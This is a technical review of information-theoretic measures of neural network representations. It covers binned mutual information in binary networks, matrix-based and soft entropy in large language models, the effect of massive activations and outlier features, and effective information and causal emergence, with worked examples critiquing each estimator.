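Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, reduced each hidden unit they measured to a single bit, which is 1 if the unit's input is positive and 0 otherwise. A layer of d units then has 2ᵈ possible patterns. The plug-in estimator counts how often each pattern occurs and puts these frequencies into the entropy formula.

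Counting works only when samples greatly outnumber patterns. For 20 independent units, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, the true entropy is 20 bits. But in a sample of 1,000 inputs, nearly every pattern is different, so the estimate is close to log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. With N samples, the estimate cannot exceed log₂ N bits. A layer at this limit appears to keep a constant amount of information, whatever it learns.

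The same shortage of samples inflates the estimated information about the label. If every pattern occurs only once, each one appears to determine its label, so even random patterns would seem to carry all 3.3 bits needed to identify one of ten equally common classes. Such a layer would sit at the maximum of both axes on an information plane.

Nothnagel and Geiger cite an existing theoretical result that the number of samples N should be at least of the order of k²/log² k, where k is the number of possible patterns. This allows about 7 binary units with 800 samples and about 10 with 10,000. For 8 units with 8 bits each, it would require about 10³⁵ samples. In their test with 1,000 samples of independent units, the estimate began to fall below the true entropy at about 7 or 8 units. Some earlier studies went far beyond these limits. One plotted binary layers of 20 units, which have about a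 million possible patterns, using at most 70,000 MNIST images.

They trained 125 configurations three times each, 375 networks in all, for 3,000 epochs, staying almost entirely within these limits. The datasets were the 12-bit task, MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). For each layer, they measured how far the average information over the last 50 epochs fell below its peak. All groups of experiments showed some compression, and in a large majority the fall was at least 25%. In one MNIST network, the last hidden layer ended with slightly more than log₂ 10 bits, which suggests that it produced roughly one pattern per digit.

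These falls do not always match the original account of a fitting phase followed by compression. In the plotted examples, information about the input was highest in the first epoch. With binary activations, small random weights already produce varied patterns, whereas in an ordinary tanh network they produce tiny activations that fall into a few bins. The initial rise in the earlier binned plots may therefore have come from the binning. In a CIFAR-10 network with only 53% accuracy, most of the compression came early, before the layer had learned much about the label.

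Nothnagel and Geiger also used Spearman's correlation to compare the final information with held-out accuracy across networks of the same type. A negative value means that networks with less information about the input tended to be more accurate. The table shows the correlations for the last hidden layer on two datasets, where A is a width that varied from 2 to 10.

| Fully connected hidden layers | MNIST | FashionMNIST |
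|---|---|---|
| 1,024–20–20–20–10 | −0.76 | −0.36 |
| 120–84–10, after convolutional layers | −0.57 | −0.29 (not significant) |
| 50–10–10 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| 1,024–20–10–A–10 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| 1,024–20–10–A–10–20–10 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

The sign of the correlation depends on the architecture and is the same for both datasets. Over all 19 combinations of dataset, architecture and layer, 12 correlations were significantly positive and 4 significantly negative. The values in the last two rows are probably positive because, when A is 2, the narrow layer can produce only four patterns, too few for ten classes, so information and accuracy are both low. As Nothnagel and Geiger point out, a layer can lose information by discarding irrelevant details or by failing to learn the task, and the total amount of information doesn't distinguish between the two.

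This is the strongest evidence so far that late compression can be a real loss of information, and that it does not reliably come with better generalisation. But the evidence covers only the smallest layers of small binary networks. Reducing every coordinate of a 4,096-dimensional residual stream to its sign would still leave 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible patterns, so any realistic sample of N inputs would give an estimate close to log₂ N.

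### Compressing the data before estimating

Information can be measured in a larger network if a few numbers can summarise each layer. In *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023) reduced each MNIST image to four numbers using an autoencoder, a network trained to compress data into a short code and reconstruct it. They reduced each layer to its first four principal components, the directions in which it varies most, and then estimated the information between the two summaries from distances between neighbouring points. On artificial images for which the true information was known, this combination of compression and estimation was accurate with only 5,000 samples.

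They applied it to a convolutional network with leaky ReLU units and small noise after each layer. The layers went through several shorter phases of fitting and compression, with no clear large-scale compression phase, and the number of phases seemed to differ between layers. The first switch to compression coincided with a faster fall in the training loss. The estimates leave out a lot, however, because MNIST images vary in about 12 or 13 independent ways and the summaries keep only four numbers.

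Butakov and colleagues also proved that such a summary can lose any amount of information. Suppose a vector has two independent coordinates, and only the one with the smaller variance is related to Y. The first principal component is the other coordinate, so a summary that keeps only this component contains no information about Y. Massive activations could cause this failure in a language model, because they would dominate the leading components while containing little information about the text.

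The Gaussian dropout used in this experiment suits large activations better than additive noise does. It multiplies each activation by a random factor close to 1, so the noise grows with the activation. If the factor has a standard deviation of 0.1, a massive value of −1,278 receives noise of about 128. Its own variation of 14.6 then carries only about 0.01 bits, compared with 7.2 bits under additive noise of 0.1.

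### Recovering a layer's input

Another way to study large networks is to measure how well a layer's input can be reconstructed from its output, instead of measuring mutual information. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, did this for nine image classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs. For each convolutional layer, they sampled the small input patches that its filters process and fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct them from the layer's output. Their score, recoverability, is the share of the patches' variance that the decoder reproduces on new images.

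In seven of the nine networks, recoverability fell from about 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one position. Much of this decline reflects architecture, since recoverability was lower when the patches varied in many more directions than the layer had output channels. To isolate the effect of training, Spiridonov and colleagues compared each trained layer with a random one of the same shape. In 10 of 13 models, including four trained on smaller datasets, the trained layers were less recoverable on average, but the differences were small, from −0.103 to +0.039. They compared finished networks, so the results don't show whether compression happens in a late phase of training.

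Recoverability and mutual information can also rank layers differently by how much they keep. Spiridonov and colleagues tested this with Gaussian patches and a known amount of noise, for which both measures have exact formulas. In three layers of one network, the trained filters carried less information than random ones at every noise level, for example 206 bits versus 261. But in two of those layers, the trained filters had higher recoverability when the noise was low. Recoverability gives most weight to the directions with the most variance, while mutual information also includes the many small variations that rise above the noise.

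That weighting would be a problem in a language model. Suppose the two massive coordinates of LLaMA2-13B appear only at the first of every 4,096 tokens, and the other coordinates are Gaussian with a median magnitude of 0.4. The massive coordinates then account for about 23% of the total variance. A decoder given only whether a token came first would achieve a recoverability of about 0.23 from less than 0.004 bits.

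## Entropy measures for large language models

Binning and counting do not scale to large language models. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, note that sorting every coordinate into 50 bins takes 50 times as much memory as the activations themselves. Researchers have therefore turned to two less computationally demanding measures, which summarise how a layer's vectors are arranged. Matrix-based entropy uses the entropy formula but does not measure information about the input, and a single massive activation can determine almost all of its value. Soft entropy comes closer to mutual information and is largely unaffected by massive activations, but outlier features could still distort it.

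### What matrix-based entropy measures

Take a prompt and stack its tokens' residual-stream vectors as the rows of a matrix. Find the direction in which the rows have the largest total squared length, then the direction at right angles to it with the largest remaining total, and so on. These totals are the squared singular values of the matrix, σ₁², σ₂² and so on, and together they add up to the squared length of all the tokens. Dividing each one by that sum gives a share pⱼ, and the matrix-based entropy is

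H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ.

A hundred token vectors of equal length, at right angles to each other, have an entropy H of log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. If they all point the same way, a single direction accounts for all of them and H is 0. Raising 2 to the power H gives an effective number of directions.

The measure therefore describes how evenly squared length is spread over directions. The shares add up to one, but they are not the probabilities of any event, and the entropy is a poor guide to how well the vectors identify the text. Suppose 1,000 tokens have vectors that point in the same direction, with lengths 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1,000. The matrix-based entropy is 0, although the lengths identify every token, which takes about 10 bits. If random noise replaced the vectors of these tokens in a 4,096-dimensional layer, the entropy would be close to 10 bits, although the vectors would contain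 no information about the text.

Rotating all the vectors together or multiplying them all by the same number leaves H unchanged. Enlarging one token's vector or one coordinate changes H, even though the enlargement is reversible. Mutual information would stay the same in all these cases.

### The drop in the middle layers

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, calculated the entropy at every layer of several models, mostly on Wikipedia text. In Pythia 410M, entropy fell sharply in the middle layers and recovered towards the end. BERT, which reads text in both directions, kept a high entropy throughout. In Mamba, which replaces attention with a running memory, entropy varied less across layers than in Pythia. Among Pythia models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the drop was greater in larger models, and in Pythia 410M it grew during training.

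Skean and colleagues interpreted the drop as an information bottleneck in the middle layers. Two other findings seemed to fit this interpretation. In nearly all of 32 tasks that use a layer's vectors to classify, cluster or compare texts, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, by 2% to 16% on average. An image model trained to predict patches in order also had a mid-depth drop, and its middle layers performed best. In four image models without this objective, accuracy kept rising towards the last layer. They concluded that the drop comes from autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each item from the earlier ones.

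Their theoretical link between matrix-based entropy and information is weaker than it looks. They prove that the mutual information between the input and the representation is bounded above by an entropy H(Z), which they interpret as matrix-based entropy calculated over a dataset, with one average vector per prompt. But the proof uses the ordinary entropy of a discrete variable, and they call the two only "analogous" in the appendix. The bound fails for matrix-based entropy. For example, if 1,000 equally likely prompts had average vectors of different lengths along one line, the mutual information would be about 10 bits and the matrix-based entropy would be 0.

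The measurements inside each layer are also evidence against a bottleneck. Skean and colleagues found only mild compression in the normalised vectors that enter attention and in the outputs of the attention and feedforward blocks. The marked drop appeared only after those outputs were added to the residual stream. Addition alone does not filter anything out, although they suggested that the residual connection filters noise. The residual connection does carry a massive activation forward, and normalisation shrinks that activation again.

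### How one long vector lowers the entropy

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traced the drop to the massive activation at the first token. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the total squared length of all the others. The norm ratio is c = M/R. The alignment α is the fraction of R that lies along the first token's direction. It is 0 if all the other vectors are at right angles to the first and 1 if they are all parallel to it.

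The theorem takes one step to prove. By definition, σ₁² is the largest total squared length in any direction, so it is at least as large as the total in the first token's own direction. The first token contributes all of M there, and the others contribute αR. Dividing M + αR by the overall total, M + R, shows that the top direction holds a share of at least

p = (c + α)/(c + 1).

The entropy is then highest if the remaining directions divide the rest equally. With r directions in all, this gives

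H ≤ −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) + (1 − p) log₂(r − 1).

Suppose a prompt has 100 ordinary tokens of length 1 and a first token of length 100, all at right angles to each other. Then M is 10,000, R is 100, c is 100 and α is 0. The top direction holds 100/101 of the total, or about 99%, and the entropy is at most about 0.15 bits. Without the first token, the entropy would be 6.6 bits.

In this situation the entropy hardly depends on the other tokens. If all 100 ordinary tokens collapsed onto a single vector, the network would lose every difference between them, but the entropy would only fall from 0.15 to 0.08 bits. Subtracting the average vector first would not help much, because the first token would still hold about 99% of the total. Scaling every token to the same length, which is roughly what RMSNorm does, would help. The entropy would then be log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits.

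Squaring the singular values makes the problem worse. A related measure, the effective rank, uses the shares of the singular values themselves. In the same example it gives 20 effective directions, compared with 1.1 from matrix-based entropy. (Skean and colleagues state a theorem that the effective rank is never the larger of the two, but the inequality runs the other way, as this example shows.)

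The size of the drop also depends on prompt length, because a longer prompt adds to R but not to M. In LLaMA2-13B, the two massive values of about 1,278 and 788 give M ≈ 2.25 million. If the other tokens have Gaussian coordinates with a median magnitude of 0.4, each has a squared length of about 1,800. With α = 0, a prompt of 100 tokens gives c ≈ 12.6 and an entropy of at most about 0.9 bits. With 4,096 tokens, c falls to 0.31 and the upper limit rises to about 10 bits, compared with a maximum of 12. The same model could therefore appear to compress strongly or weakly depending on the length of the prompt.

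### Evidence from trained models

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, including Pythia, LLaMA3, Qwen2 and Gemma, on about 7,500 school mathematics problems. The vector of the first token, usually a special start token placed before the text, grew to between 1,000 and 10,000 times its earlier length, usually within the first few layers. At the same layers, the entropy dropped and attention sinks appeared. The correlation between layer-to-layer changes in the length of this vector and in the entropy was −0.9 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.18 across models. LLaMA3 8B was the exception because its first token's vector is long in almost every layer, leaving few changes to correlate.

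Similar patterns appeared in code, web text and harder mathematics, and in three models with between 70 and 120 billion parameters, though these models were tested on only one prompt. In Pythia 410M and 6.9B, the first token's long vector, the entropy drop and the attention sinks all emerged after about 1,000 training steps. In Gemma 7B, the first token's vector is long from the start, and the early layers produce the same imbalance by shrinking the other tokens' vectors.

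The correlation is unsurprising, since the theorem implies that entropy must drop once c is large. The entropy also followed the theoretical limit closely, which is more informative. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the two were almost equal, so the norm ratio, the alignment and the number of directions were enough to predict the measured entropy.

To test whether massive activations cause the drop in entropy and the attention sinks, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues stopped a feedforward block from adding its output to the first token. In LLaMA3 8B, doing this in the first layer kept the norm of the first token's vector within a factor of two of the other tokens' norms. Entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02 bits, and the share of attention heads with a sink on the first token fell from at least 85% to zero. Their main plots instead show normalised entropy, which runs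 from 0 to 1. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up the massive activation in several stages, so removing one stage only partly reduced the entropy drop, while removing all of them eliminated it. In some models, sinks remained even though the entropy no longer fell.

### A stage of computation or one dominant token

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues see the drop as part of a real stage of computation. In their account, early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers compress it, and late layers refine it to predict the next token. There is good evidence that the middle layers work differently. A measure of how widely attention spreads falls from about 0.7 to between 0.3 and 0.4 after the first few layers. Linear classifiers trained on a layer's vectors are most accurate between 25% and 75% of the way through the network, while next-token predictions improve most near the end.

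None of this evidence shows that the middle layers compress information about the text. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues write that a few dominant directions "preserve high-level context while discarding redundancies", but the most dominant direction by far is that of the first token. When this is the special start token, its vector is the same for every prompt, so it contains no information about the text. The ablation does not favour their account either, because the entropy should recover whether the massive activation organises a stage of computation or merely dominates the statistic.

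A better test would be to omit the first token from the matrix while leaving the model intact. This would show whether the other tokens also become concentrated in fewer directions. To better test the link with performance, an analyst could train the linear classifiers on the middle layers of a model without the massive activation. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained theirs on intact models.

Retraining experiments also provide evidence against the entropy drop being a necessary stage. Sun, Canziani and colleagues changed the normalisation, which shrank massive activations without making predictions worse. If the entropy drop shrinks too, as the theorem suggests it should, then good predictions do not require the drop.

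The format of the prompt can also determine whether the drop occurs. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* reports that three Gemma models, including Gemma 7B, had massive activations only with the start token. But Sun, Chen and colleagues found them in the same positions with or without it in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B. Anyone comparing the entropy of different models therefore needs to report how the prompts began.

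The evidence favours the simpler explanation that most of the drop in matrix-based entropy occurs because one nearly constant token dominates the measure. The middle layers may still do something distinctive, such as limiting the exchange of information between tokens, but attention patterns show this more directly than entropy does.

### Entropy as a score for layers

Researchers continue to treat high matrix-based entropy as a sign of informative layers. *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) cites Skean and colleagues for the idea that higher entropy indicates more information and more diverse features. Yet on one of its tasks, counting in self-referring text, entropy was unusually high and the new method did worse than the standard one. Skean and colleagues themselves found that nearly all their measures, including entropy, were inversely related to task performance across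 the layers of Pythia 410M.

*Surfing the Activation Wave* (Goel, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) applies entropy to speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together. The draft model uses the hidden states of a few of the large model's layers. In Qwen3-4B, choosing three layers with high joint entropy increased the average number of accepted tokens by 1.6% to 2.2% over the usual choice of layers, and the set with the lowest entropy performed worst.

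This result is useful for a rule that takes little compute, but it does not show that entropy measures information. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first layer had high entropy, so Goel and colleagues added a condition that a layer used on its own must come from the second half of the network. In Qwen3-4B, they divided the entropy curve into three regions, with the second starting at layer 7. The model's massive activation also appears at layer 7, so the boundary may simply reflect that activation.

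The singular values can be informative about attention sinks. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) predicted from current attention whether a sink would form in the next layer. Adding five summaries of the singular values, one of them an entropy, raised average precision from 0.857 to 0.913 (the maximum is 1). *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that gated attention weakened both the sinks and the concentration of variance in a few directions throughout training. Singular values describe geometry, and both results use them that way.

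### How soft entropy works

Soft entropy replaces hard bins with gradual assignment to a set of reference points. Conklin introduced the estimator in a 2025 thesis, and *Learning is Forgetting* applies it to language models. For each layer, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Divide every token's vector by its length, so that only its direction remains.
2. Choose 100 reference points at random on the sphere of vectors with length 1.
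3. Calculate the cosine between the token's vector and each reference point, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
4. Divide the cosines by a temperature ε and apply a softmax, which turns them into 100 positive weights that add up to one. The closest points get the most weight.
5. Average the weights over all tokens, calculate the entropy of the result, and divide by log 100 so that the maximum is 1.

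To estimate mutual information, the method repeats step 5 for each group of tokens that share a label, such as the same word. It averages the resulting entropies, giving common labels more weight, and subtracts this average from the overall entropy. It then averages the result over all layers. If knowing the word typically halved the number of reference points in use, from 100 to 50, the mutual information would be 1 bit out of 6.6, or 0.15 on the normalised scale.

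The temperature has to depend on the number of coordinates. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles, so with a fixed temperature, all the cosines would look alike and every layer would seem evenly spread. Conklin and colleagues calibrate ε so that the greatest possible departure from an even spread equals log m, where m is the number of reference points. For d coordinates this gives approximately

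ε = 1/√(2d log m),

with a natural logarithm. For 4,096 coordinates and 100 points, ε is about 0.005. The cosine between two random vectors is typically about 0.016, or three times as large. A reference point two standard deviations closer than average therefore gets more than 400 times the weight of an average one, so each token is assigned mostly to a few points.

### Compression during pre-training

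Conklin and colleagues used the estimator to revisit the fitting and compression phases that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had described in tiny networks. They mainly studied OLMo2, a family of open models with checkpoints from throughout training. The input label X was the current token, either alone or with up to three tokens before it, and the output label Y was the same number of tokens after it. Z was the current token's vector. They called I(X;Z) complexity and I(Y;Z) expressivity, and estimated both from 10,000 passages of web text.

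In the 7-billion-parameter model, expressivity rose until the prediction loss began to level off, and then complexity fell slowly for most of training. The 32-billion-parameter model behaved similarly. The 1-billion-parameter model's representations expanded but then oscillated without compressing much. Size alone does not explain the difference, because in the older Pythia family the 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed while the 6.9-billion-parameter one was still expanding late in training. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the larger Pythia model was undertrained, since it was trained on less than a tenth as much text as the OLMo2 models.

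They also compared finished models from six families with their average scores on six benchmarks. The table shows rank correlations across 47 models, with X and Y reduced to single tokens.

| Measure | Correlation with benchmark performance |
|---|---|
| Complexity, I(X;Z) | −0.38 |
| Expressivity, I(Y;Z) | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Expressivity divided by complexity | 0.52 |
| Information about which of two answers people preferred | 0.76 |

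The ratio in the third row, which Conklin and colleagues call optimality, did not predict how well models followed precise instructions (0.07), but preference information did to some extent (0.39). Preference information may predict general performance partly because the preferred answers in their dataset were often more correct.

These correlations are interesting because no benchmark questions were deliberately included in the web text. They do not show that compression causes good performance, since newer training methods could improve both the scores and the ratio. The 47 models also provide fewer than 47 independent comparisons, because models from the same family share training data and methods.

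### How close the models are to the bottleneck bound

Conklin and colleagues conclude that the models approach optimal compression, by which they mean the line where expressivity equals complexity. They could not calculate the true information bottleneck bound for vocabularies larger than about 50,000 tokens, so they assumed that it follows this line until the representation has captured everything the input reveals about the output. They acknowledge that the line is generally looser than the true bound.

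The line may not be a bound for the labels Conklin and colleagues used. It comes from the data processing inequality, which applies if the vector is related to the following text only through X. That holds when X is the entire preceding text, but not when X is just the current token, because the vector also contains information about earlier words that can help predict the next one. Expressivity can therefore exceed complexity. In the comparison with four-token labels, some models appeared to cross the line, which they attribute to noise from sparse data.

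Sparse data can also move the estimates towards the line. If every four-token sequence occurred only once in the sample, each label would select a single vector, whether it described the text before or the text after. The average entropy given X would then equal the average entropy given Y, so complexity would equal expressivity and the model would appear optimal even if its weights were random. The actual data are less extreme, but longer sequences are rarer, and the models did come closer to the line as the labels grew longer. Conklin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that training favours representations of words in context. Running the same analysis on an untrained network would show how much of the effect comes from rare labels.

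The fall in complexity with single-token labels is better evidence of a change during training, because most tokens occur many times in the sample. It is less clear whether the change is a loss of information, because the estimator uses only directions and assigns them coarsely to 100 points.

### Outliers after normalisation

Conklin and colleagues checked that the two phases remained with 50 reference points instead of 100, and with two other datasets. They did not test the effect of massive activations or outlier features, but one can work out roughly what each would do.

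Massive activations should have little effect on the entropy after normalisation. The first token's vector then has the same length as any other, so it contributes only 1/512 of the average in a 512-token passage. Even if it pointed in a completely different direction from the rest, it could change a layer's entropy by at most about 0.03 bits out of 6.6. By contrast, in the earlier example of matrix-based entropy, one token in 101 changed the result by more than 6 bits.

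Outlier features are a bigger problem because they affect many tokens and normalisation does not remove them. Suppose one coordinate equals 100 at every token, in line with the largest outlier features in *QUIK*, and the other 4,095 are independent Gaussians with standard deviation 1. The outlier then accounts for about 71% of each vector's squared length, so all the normalised vectors point in roughly the same direction. A reference point that is one standard deviation closer than average to that direction gets about 13 times the weight for every token in any text.

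The outlier therefore reduces the influence of the ordinary coordinates. The standard deviation between tokens of the cosines divided by the temperature is about 3 without the outlier and about 1.6 with it, although the ordinary coordinates are unchanged. If the outlier had grown from 0 to 100 during training, the estimated information about the input should have fallen, which would look like compression on an information plane. Expressivity would also shrink, and the ratio between the two could rise or fall.

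The network itself does not necessarily lose information, because the learned scaling factors in RMSNorm can shrink the outlier coordinate and enlarge the rest before the next block processes them. Soft entropy does not rescale coordinates this way, but an analyst could add such a step by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation before step 1, using the same means and standard deviations at every checkpoint. If complexity no longer fell after this change, outlier features would be the likely cause of the original fall.

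## Effective information in neural networks

The estimates so far depend on the inputs a network receives. Effective information is instead the mutual information between a system's input and its output when the input is set to maximum-entropy noise, the most unpredictable noise possible. Heavy tails in the data can still affect this measure, even though the noise itself has no tails. If activations are continuous, researchers have to choose the range of the noise, and a single extreme activation can determine that range.

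### A system with four states

*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a system with four states. From states 1, 2 and 3 it moves to any of those three with equal probability, and from state 4 it always stays in state 4. Maximum-entropy noise means starting in each state with probability 1/4. The next state is then equally likely to be any of the four, so it has 2 bits of entropy. Knowing the starting state leaves log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits of uncertainty if that state is 1, 2 or 3, and none if it is 4, which averages 1.19 bits. The effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

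Someone who only watched the system would instead measure a mutual information of 0. A run that starts in state 4 never leaves it, and a run that starts elsewhere never reaches it. Within either run, the current state gives no information about the next one. *Reconciling emergences* (2020) notes that natural and maximum-entropy distributions can differ greatly in systems like this, which can settle into separate groups of states.

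Effective information is low if the next state is random or if different states lead to the same one. When every state leads to state 1, the system is perfectly predictable, but its effective information is 0 because the starting state makes no difference.

### Why random inputs make the measure causal

Observed mutual information can come from a shared cause. Suppose the activations of units A and B both become large at the first token because the units read the same coordinate of the residual stream. The activations share information although neither unit affects the other. If an experimenter sets A to random values, B does not respond, and the mutual information drops to zero. Any mutual information that remains after such an intervention must come from A's influence on B. Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*,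 compare this intervention to randomisation in scientific experiments.

This argument requires the inputs to be chosen at random, independently of the shared cause, but they don't have to be uniformly distributed. Using a uniform distribution is a separate choice that affects how much information is measured. If the four-state system started in state 4 half the time and in each of the other states a sixth of the time, the information would be 1 bit instead of 0.81 bits.

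Erik Hoel's theory of causal emergence depends on this choice. It compares a system's effective information before and after someone groups its states. If states 1, 2 and 3 become one state, the system has two states and always stays where it is, so its effective information is 1 bit. Hoel calls the increase of 0.19 bits causal emergence. (A rival theory defines emergence by synergy.)

In this example, the increase comes entirely from changing the noise. Uniform noise over the two groups starts the system in state 4 half the time, and that distribution already gave 1 bit without grouping. If the input distribution is fixed, grouping cannot add information, by the data processing inequality. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised this as a criticism of the theory. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) replies that even with the observed distribution, some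 individual transitions become more informative after grouping, though their average does not. It also finds emergence with other measures of causation. This defends the wider idea of emergence, but effective information still increases only if the distribution changes.

### Continuous activations need a range

A continuous variable has a maximum-entropy distribution only under some constraint. Among distributions confined to the range from −L to L, the uniform distribution has the highest differential entropy, ln(2L) nats, which grows without bound as L increases. If the variance is fixed instead, the Gaussian has the highest entropy. Without some noise or error in the system, the information is usually infinite.

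Chvykov and Hoel (2020), in *Causal Geometry*, illustrate both requirements with a dimmer switch. Its position runs from 0 to 1, a user sets it with a small error δ, and an observer measures the brightness with a small error ε. If brightness is proportional to position, the effective information is approximately

−½ ln[2πe(ε² + δ²)].

With both errors at 0.03, the effective information is 1.74 nats, or 2.5 bits. An on-off switch provides at most 1 bit. But for one nonlinear dimmer, Chvykov and Hoel found that the on-off version had more effective information once the errors were large, because the middle positions had become too hard to tell apart. Changing the allowed inputs can therefore raise or lower it.

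The output of a sigmoid unit always lies between 0 and 1, but the coordinates of a residual stream have no fixed bounds.

### Perturbing a layer with noise

Marrow and colleagues measured effective information in small networks, one pair of neighbouring layers at a time:

1. Set every unit in the first layer to an independent random value, spread evenly over its activation range.
2. Calculate the second layer's activations.
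3. Sort the activations of both layers into equal-width bins.
4. Repeat this for 10 million samples and calculate the mutual information between the layers' joint binned states.

One network classified iris flowers from four measurements and had layers of 4, 5, 5 and 3 units. The other classified MNIST digits and had layers of 25, 6, 6 and 5 units. To keep the calculation feasible, Marrow and colleagues shrank the images to 5 by 5 pixels and used only the digits 0 to 4. With eight bins per unit, a layer of 6 units has about 262,000 joint states, and a layer of 20 would have about 10¹⁸.

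In three training runs per task, effective information changed most when the training loss was falling fastest, and it stayed generally flat once the networks began to overfit. Marrow and colleagues interpret this flatness to mean that the causal structure had stopped changing. It also means that the measure did not indicate when performance on the training and test data began to diverge.

They also split effective information into two parts. Sensitivity is the sum of the information that each unit transmits to each unit in the next layer when it is perturbed alone. Degeneracy is the amount lost because connections overlap, so that

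effective information = sensitivity − degeneracy.

In hidden and output layers, sensitivity often rose before degeneracy did. Layers differed more in the MNIST network than in the iris network, and redundant layers added to the MNIST network barely changed during training. Marrow and colleagues suggest that differences between layers may help a network generalise, but two tasks with three runs each are too few to establish that.

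### What the bins contribute

For a single connection between two units, effective information rises with the weight and then falls. Marrow and colleagues found the peak at a weight of e (about 2.72) for sigmoid, coth(1) (about 1.31) for tanh, and 1 for ReLU. The number of bins (8, 16, 32 or 64) changed the height of the curve but not its shape.

Saturation explains the fall for sigmoid and tanh, but ReLU does not saturate for positive inputs. Its fall probably occurs because the bins cover a fixed range. Suppose the input and the bins both run from 0 to 1, and outputs above 1 go into the top bin. With 64 bins, a weight of 1 gives 6 bits. A weight of 2 sends half the inputs to the top bin, and the result drops to about 3.5 bits. If the output bins ran from 0 to 2 instead, the peak would move to a weight of 2. The "most informative" ReLU weight would then depend on the analyst's bins as much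 as on the network.

Marrow and colleagues argue that their values converge, and that this contradicts the idea that information in a deterministic network is always infinite. The values converge as the number of samples grows, but only for a fixed number of bins. In the example with a weight of 1, each doubling of the number of bins adds one bit.

### The formula in the Neural Information Squeezer

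Zhang and Liu (2022), in *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence*, avoid bins by treating a network's prediction errors as Gaussian noise. Their method trains a network to compress a system's state into fewer numbers and to predict how those numbers will change. It then calculates the effective information of the part that makes the predictions. For a network with n inputs and n outputs, the derivation has four steps:

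1. Draw the input uniformly from a box in which every coordinate runs from −L to L. Its differential entropy is n ln(2L).
2. Treat each output as the network's prediction plus Gaussian noise, whose variance σᵢ² is the mean squared prediction error. Once the input is known, only this noise is uncertain, and its entropy is ½ ln(2πeσᵢ²) for each output.
3. Near each input, approximate the network by a linear map, the matrix of partial derivatives called the Jacobian J. This map multiplies volumes by |det J|, so the entropy of the output is about n ln(2L) plus the average of ln|det J| over the box.
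4. Subtract the entropy in step 2 from the entropy in step 3.

The result is

EI ≈ n ln(2L) + E[ln|det J|] − ½ Σᵢ ln(2πeσᵢ²).

(The theorem in Zhang and Liu's main text has σᵢ² where the proof in their appendix has its logarithm.) In *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems*, Liu, Yuan and Zhang (2024) later derived an exact theory for linear systems with Gaussian noise. In this theory, the greatest possible causal emergence depends mainly on the principal eigenvalues of the system's matrix.

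The approximation in step 3 assumes that different inputs lead to different outputs. If a network outputs |x|, the slope has magnitude 1 almost everywhere, so the formula gives the same answer as for a network that outputs x. For |x|, this answer is too high by ln 2 nats, or one bit, because the formula does not account for the lost sign.

The formula can also greatly underestimate effective information. Zhang and Liu set effective information to about zero if the determinant is zero everywhere, reasoning that the output must then be constant. But RMSNorm gives every vector the same length, if we ignore the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. It therefore loses one dimension out of thousands, which is enough to make the determinant zero. By this rule, a normalised vector would carry almost no information about the original, even though it keeps the original's direction exactly.

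### How one activation adds 6.9 nats

Take a network with one input and one output that computes y = x, with a typical prediction error of σ = 0.01. Since the slope is 1, its log-determinant is 0, and the formula becomes

EI ≈ ln(2L/0.01) − ½ ln(2πe).

Suppose nearly all activations lie between −1 and 1, but one is 1,000. Setting L = 1 to cover the typical activations gives 3.88 nats, while setting L = 1,000 to include the largest gives 10.79 nats. The difference is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, although the network and its errors are the same.

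The second choice follows a rule from *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which extends Zhang and Liu's method. The rule makes L large enough for the box to contain every state in the data. Using Gaussian noise with the sample variance would reduce the problem but not remove it. One value of 1,000 among 999 ordinary ones would still add about 3.5 nats, because it inflates the standard deviation.

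The same L applies to every coordinate of a vector, so one activation of 1,000 in a 4,096-dimensional vector would add 6.9 nats per coordinate, or about 28,300 nats in total. If each coordinate had its own range, the total would rise by only 6.9 nats.

### Dimension averaging

Zhang and Liu divide effective information by the number of dimensions, because otherwise larger systems would usually score higher. In the vector example, this average rises by 6.9 nats with a shared range and by 0.002 nats with separate ranges. Zhang and Liu then measure causal emergence as the average for the compressed system minus the average for the original, so that L cancels.

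Averaging information over dimensions can make a loss look like a gain. If a system has four dimensions and 6 nats, its average is 1.5 nats per dimension. A compressed version with one dimension and 2 nats has a higher average, so the measured emergence is 0.5 nats even though the total has fallen by 4 nats. However, the method did find the correct number of dimensions for a simulated spring. The network received two noisy measurements of position and two of velocity, and emergence peaked at two dimensions.

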